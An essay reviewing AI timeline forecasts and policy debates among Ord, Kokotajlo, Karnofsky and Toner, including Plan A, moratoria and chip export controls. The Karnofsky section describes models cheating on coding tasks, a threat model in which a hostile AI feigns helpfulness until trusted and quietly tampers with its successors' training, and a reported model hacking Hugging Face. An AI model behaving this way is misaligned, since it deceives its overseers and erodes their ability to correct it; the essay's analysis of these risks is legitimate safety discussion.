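| Metaculus | Start of 2025 | Strong AGI | July 2031 |
| Metaculus | January 2026 | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| Wiblin | January 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2029 or 2030 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
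| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median end of 2028 |

Kokotajlo's milestone could come well before Ord's. The two would be close together in a fast intelligence explosion, but Ord doesn't expect one. So the ten-year gap reflects disagreement about both when AI will replace AI researchers and what happens next. Redwood Research forecasts the same event as Kokotajlo and puts the probability at slightly under 30% by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Its disagreement with Kokotajlo is smaller than Ord's, but still large for people looking at much the same evidence.

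Kokotajlo's view has been fairly steady. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (October 2025), his median for AGI was 2029. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he bases his forecast mainly on METR's graph and AI revenue. Automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and he expects AGI to arrive when AI revenue is well below that. He doesn't think Anthropic can keep up its recent growth, which would take it to $10 trillion in two years. But even at OpenAI's slower pace, about threefold a year, revenue would reach the level at which he expects AGI by the early 2030s.

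The revenue argument is the weaker of the two. Customers will spend trillions on AI only if it can do a large share of the world's work, so extending the revenue trend that far assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Kokotajlo makes a stronger case when he says that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning would soon stall, and that each barrier they named was overcome within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do, but that this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data.

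Ord answers that AI research is much more than programming. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that even instant programming might not change timelines much, because someone still has to work out which changes to a model's basic design would solve its long-standing problems. He saw little evidence in July that AI could do this. Even if AI could replace every researcher, he thinks progress might level off as the systems became harder to improve. He mentions Davidson's rough guess of five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Ord notes that if the last five years of progress had happened in one, it would have been very disruptive but would have left people with a technology they could more or less manage.

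He still counts self-improvement among the biggest issues in AI. Capabilities could speed up more than safety research does. A misaligned model could pass its goals on to the successors it helps build, and society could skip the smaller accidents it usually learns from. A company one year behind could suddenly be five years behind.

Wiblin told Ord that he struggles to believe AGI could take until 2040, by which time the industry might have 10,000 times as much compute. Ord expects growth in compute to slow around 2030. AI companies have so far grown partly by taking chip production away from phones and other products, and the chipmaker TSMC can't quickly expand tenfold. He adds that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that would suggest something else is needed. This is a good answer to Wiblin, but it doesn't affect Kokotajlo's forecast, which has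 AGI arriving before the slowdown starts.

The same is true of Ord's argument about experience. He imagines a superintelligence emerging from a data centre like a brilliant new graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. Learning a senior role might take it six months to 20 years. Ord accepts that thousands of copies could speed this up by pooling what they learn, but Wiblin points out that they would all be living through the same year. Ord says pooling would therefore help with rare clients but not with crises that come once in 30 years. The need for experience could considerably delay the effects on the economy, but it would delay the automation of AI research much less, because AI systems are already getting work experience inside AI companies.

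### The best of Ord's 14 mistakes

Ord lists 14 mistakes that people make about timelines. One is to extend a trend without knowing what level it has to reach. Even if METR's graph continues perfectly, it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI.

That is true, but it may not add much time. If the horizon starts at 16 hours in July 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2028. It would reach a whole career of 80,000 hours, 40 times longer, in the summer of 2030, less than two years later.

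A stronger item on the list is the belief that the current benchmark is the last one. Ord used to think that AI was perhaps one benchmark away from the goal, and now wonders whether it could be ten. In little more than a year, reasoning models went from solving a few per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition to solving nearly all of them, but a great deal of mathematics remained. If AI lacks an ability that METR doesn't measure, as in the café example, doubling the horizon won't show how far away it is.

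Ord's 80% range for AGI's arrival runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he can't rule out nine months. He argues that this uncertainty doesn't entitle a minister to pick whichever date is convenient. He compares the situation to a volcano that some experts think will erupt within a year and others say will take ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

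### Ord's doubts, five months later

The evidence on AI's research judgement was thin when Ord spoke. Anthropic had picked out cases where its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, and AI models judged that Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was only 20%.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a much better test in "TasteVal" (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Deciding which experiments to run is part of the research judgement that Ord had seen little evidence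 of in July.

The result also bears on Wiblin's main reason for thinking that automated research might disappoint, that companies would run short of chips for experiments. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient needs less than half the compute to learn the same thing. But better tools don't always mean faster progress. One AI researcher told Wiblin that work which took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the field had moved at about the same speed because the problems had got harder. Opus 5.5 also didn't choose its own tasks. Choosing a good experiment for a given problem is a different skill from noticing that everyone is working on the wrong problem, or from inventing a new kind of architecture.

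AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Wiblin was impressed but slightly surprised that AI hadn't done more in mathematics by then. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

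Ord had said that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and sometimes invent whole new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He said that AI had shown no sign of inventing fields, but he never said that it couldn't prove hard theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict him, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859 and Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Ord's remaining position is hard to test, because a computer can check a proof, but it can take decades to see whether a new theory was worth having.

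## Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Daniel Kokotajlo on what companies and governments should do

Holden Karnofsky rates humanity's handling of AI as "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. He gave the rating in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, released in October 2025, three months after he and Wiblin recorded it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He warns listeners that he isn't neutral, which matters because much of his argument defends companies like Anthropic staying in the race.

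### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky disagrees with the many people worried about AI who think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back but each does better by pushing ahead. He accepts that racing in that situation would be wrong, like dropping litter, but says too many of the companies' competitors don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others, he suspects, would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. He says these competitors would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily.

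Karnofsky expects that AI progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. Staying away could still make sense if other people reasoned the same way and so made the same choice, but he sees almost no such link between his decision and theirs. He compares the situation to fighting back when tigers attack you in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

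Wiblin replied that the picture may have been accurate around 2020, when there were only two or three serious companies, all with anxious leaders, and restraint by one might have restrained the others. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought the extra time would have been worth less then, because few people would have used it well. Wiblin also suggested that today's executives may be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky doubted it, and said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly thinking this. He would be astonished if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

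A year later, many people in the industry said it openly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which roughly defines the dilemma Karnofsky rejects. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures on 2 August, according to Willison (2026), including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. That same week, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

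The statement is a little embarrassing for Karnofsky. The signatures are good evidence that many senior people at OpenAI, Google and Meta would like to be able to slow down. But signing committed them to little, and they asked for the option of a slowdown rather than for a slowdown. None of the twenty signatories at the top of the statement's website is from Musk's company or from China. Karnofsky had also said that the problem should be solvable if the leading companies all press on only because the others do, but that a couple of companies that simply don't care would change the answer. We can't judge from the signatures how much damage companies unwilling to slow down could do.

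Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in November 2026, when Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

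The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, models the effect on the arrival of dangerous AI as a median delay of two or three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and all these numbers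 come from its own model.

The six-week delay is compatible with Karnofsky's reasoning. He thinks Anthropic would be wrong to give up its place at the frontier for a pause that nobody else joins, and a delay this short probably doesn't risk that. He would want a company to stop if it had an AI capable of unlimited harm and concrete signs that the AI meant to do it. In less clear cases, he would ask whether an announcement would frighten governments and rivals into acting, or whether they would laugh and carry on. Amodei, one of the statement's best-known signatories, wants the race to go more slowly but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

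### Safety measures cheap enough to copy

Karnofsky's alternative to withdrawing is modelled on animal welfare campaigns. While he ran Open Philanthropy, it funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters outside could be enough to get a pledge, and he thinks companies have kept perhaps half of these pledges or more. A law would have done more for the hens but was far harder to win. The campaign worked because the change was cheap, and Karnofsky wants people to invent similarly cheap changes that AI companies could be asked to make.

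Some of these measures already exist. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The company put a lot of effort into getting them to work, then more into making them cheap enough for competitors to use. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its servers at once, so that a thief would struggle to copy a whole model. Karnofsky says that in future, developers might make a lot of progress just by finding the cases where training accidentally rewarded a model for lying or cheating, and removing them.

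Wiblin objected that as competition gets fiercer, Anthropic may end up spending everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". His main answer was that many of Anthropic's best people work there because it spends money on safety, so the spending partly pays for itself.

The safety measures that spread most easily may be the ones that make money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is now standard across the industry. Karnofsky counts it as a possible success, but he admits that critics call it a commercial improvement that has little to do with safety. It would be stronger evidence that safety measures spread if companies copied one whose only benefit is safety.

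Karnofsky helped to run one such test in 2023, when he worked with METR on responsible scaling policies. In these, a company says what safeguards it will have in place once its models reach a given level of ability. Almost every major AI company now has such a policy, and lawmakers have borrowed heavily from them, but it is much less clear that the most demanding parts have spread. Outsiders took the policies as promises to stop whenever the safeguards weren't ready, even if rivals didn't. But METR's original version let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally dangerous models, as long as it was open about this. Karnofsky thinks some companies promised things they would never do and shouldn't do.

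In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky's playbook had four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. He keeps all four in the 2025 interview, but he now expects less from governments after watching moderate attempts at regulation "go down in flames". He also worries more about saboteurs giving a model secret loyalties than about thieves stealing it.

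### Success without dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, once proposed that humanity should aim for "death with dignity", meaning that it was doomed but could at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky replies that humanity might put up a terrible fight and win anyway. He cites COVID-19 as a precedent, because he thinks most of the policy response was poor but vaccines arrived quickly and rescued the situation. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, he puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if people stay reckless, which he considers far too much risk to take.

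In his story, companies first build AIs that are about as capable as people and only partly aligned. He points out that plenty of humans would like to rule the world, but since they can't, most follow the rules and do useful work. AIs with a similar mixture of motives might do the same. Within a few months, huge numbers of copies could do thousands or even millions of person-years of work on alignment, measuring the risks, and ways for rivals to enforce agreements without trusting each other. This work would have to happen before anyone built a superintelligence.

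Part of Karnofsky's optimism comes from how AI has developed. Older diagrams of machine intelligence put the village idiot next to Einstein, which implied that AI would quickly pass both. He says GPT-4 had passed the village idiot by 2023. Two and a half years later, researchers still had models clever enough to be worth studying but not to take over. Those models often cheated on coding tasks, but he saw little sign of them trying to gather money or power.

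Wiblin thought this needed too much luck, because society would have to survive misaligned AI, then human power grabs, then whatever dangerous technologies AI invents. Karnofsky answered that the same AI workforce could help with all of these problems, and that most things that go wrong don't end civilisation. He added that people could have drawn up an equally frightening list before the Industrial Revolution.

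A bigger problem is that a hostile AI could look just like a well-behaved one during the months when Karnofsky hopes to get useful work out of AIs. He says himself that its best plan would be to be helpful and honest, wait until people have put it in charge of everything, and at most tamper quietly with the training of its successors. He thought the models of 2025 were too unreliable to hide anything for long, but that reassurance weakens with each new generation.

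Kokotajlo relies on the same point. In a July 2026 interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Rodriguez said that an OpenAI model had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and asked why companies couldn't keep fixing such failures as they appeared. Kokotajlo replied that the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. He also expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their training. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could solve alignment in a few years. That would be 100 billion person-years of work every year, vastly more than Karnofsky has in mind, so the two disagree about both how hard the problem is and how many AIs will be working on it.

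### Toner on chips and China

American companies often say that they can't slow down because China won't. Helen Toner is interim director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and was one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Altman in 2023. In her 2019 interview, she thought talk of an AI arms race was premature. In an interview recorded in September 2025 and released that November, she was happy to say that the US and China were competing, but she still objected to the word "race", which implies a finish line and a winner who takes everything. The word would be accurate if the first country to build self-improving AI stayed ahead for good, but she doesn't think anyone knows that it would.

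Toner also doubts that China's leaders are pursuing superintelligence as single-mindedly as the leading American companies, though she thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek is. Official documents are ambiguous on this point because Chinese uses the same term for AGI and for ordinary general-purpose AI. When Wiblin asked whether the United States was on track to stop China stealing its best models, she answered "No." If she is right, there is less reason to take risks to build them first, although a stolen model is much less useful to a country without enough chips to run it.

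This is why she worries about where the chips go. In 2025 the US government provisionally approved large data centres in the Gulf, and according to press reports the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Toner understands the appeal, because the Gulf has energy and land, while data centres in the United States wait for permits and strain the grid. She would have few objections if the United States fully controlled the site, as it would a military base. But the more control the UAE's rulers get, the closer the deal comes to giving a world-class supercomputer to a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties, puts dissidents through mass trials and has close ties to China.

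Toner says the companies' usual answer, that China will sell chips if America doesn't, is "totally disconnected from the reality" because China is struggling to make enough for itself. Even some of Huawei's most impressive recent chips depended on TSMC parts that Huawei had obtained through a front company.

That reply is very good for September 2025, but it gets weaker as China expands its chip production. Toner says she hasn't seen good evidence on how much American restrictions speed up that expansion. She quite likes the idea of renting computing power to other countries instead of selling them chips, since the United States could then cut off a dangerous customer. Wiblin points out that even allies would dislike being so easy to cut off, and might look for another supplier.

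Toner told Wiblin that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". She said China knows that the Americans are usually keener to talk, so it withholds meetings to get concessions. American diplomats remember that in 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets. By most accounts, the theft resumed within months. At talks about AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent AI experts, while China sent specialists in dealing with Americans.

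The two governments are now talking. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (September 2026) in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in "The AI arms race has a new front". The US Treasury secretary added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Toner's description is out of date, but her reasons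 for caution still apply. Xi's promise to Obama failed even though it was more specific than anything from Shenzhen.

### Plan A

A deal that depends less on promises is the subject of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez four principles:

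- Buy time, by keeping AI research at something like a normal pace.
- Make research fully transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models and what values they put into them. Customers' conversations would stay private.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the progress reversible. Computing power will keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much of it. The parties would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

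Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

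In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop at AI that outperforms top human experts. Life would still change quickly, since the economy could double every year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and everyone would live on a share of the proceeds.

The authors think a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is convincing while the open projects are advancing. But once they stop at an agreed level, a secret project only has to get past that level, and it could use all the research the others have published. The fourth principle also looks fragile, since countries would have to destroy their newest data centres just when they had stopped trusting each other.

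Kokotajlo defends Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse, not because he thinks it is safe. He and his co-authors put the chance that the world follows it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even then, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply only a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

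He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Shulman fears that an early pause would let less careful rivals catch up, and Lifland partly agrees. Lifland would still pause research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have America resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

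### Ord's moratorium

Toby Ord also wants the two countries to agree not to build superintelligence, but he would call the agreement a moratorium rather than a pause, because a pause ends by default unless its supporters keep winning the argument. A moratorium would last until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Ord thinks the burden of proof belongs on those who want to lift it, because nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord also expects agreement to get easier, since gradual progress would let both governments see the danger for themselves.

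Ord disputes the common claim that nobody could verify such a deal, saying that most people who make it have thought about it for less than a day. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear bombers, someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see the result. Ord suggests that the two countries making an AI deal could destroy AI chips in matching numbers. Other options include inspections, and chips that report their location and shut down if someone blocks the signal.

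The bomber example shows that clever verification methods can take years to invent, which is a good reason to start now. It applies less exactly to chips. Sawing up a bomber proves that it is gone, and the rest could be counted from spy planes, but nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Better software also lets the same chips do more each year, so any limit on hardware would have to keep tightening.

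Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, computing power might accumulate, or many companies might end up just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it lifted. Plan A would increase the number of these companies, because it deliberately helps others catch up. But a long moratorium might come to seem normal, and investors might stop betting on superintelligence. If stockpiled computing power were the main worry, governments could restrict the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. Toner already considers that equipment the best target for export controls, because a country that loses access to it can't buy it elsewhere.

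Ord also thinks people underrate moral pressure. Like MacAskill, he cites human cloning and genetic engineering. He adds that the intellectuals of 1880 to 1920 assumed people would breed better humans once they knew how, and would be baffled that we haven't. Women's suffrage is a better example, since it required men to share power they already held. Ord would like a similar norm against research that makes AI more capable by letting it reason in ways people can't read, and he told Wiblin that anyone who created that technology might be one of the worst people who ever lived.
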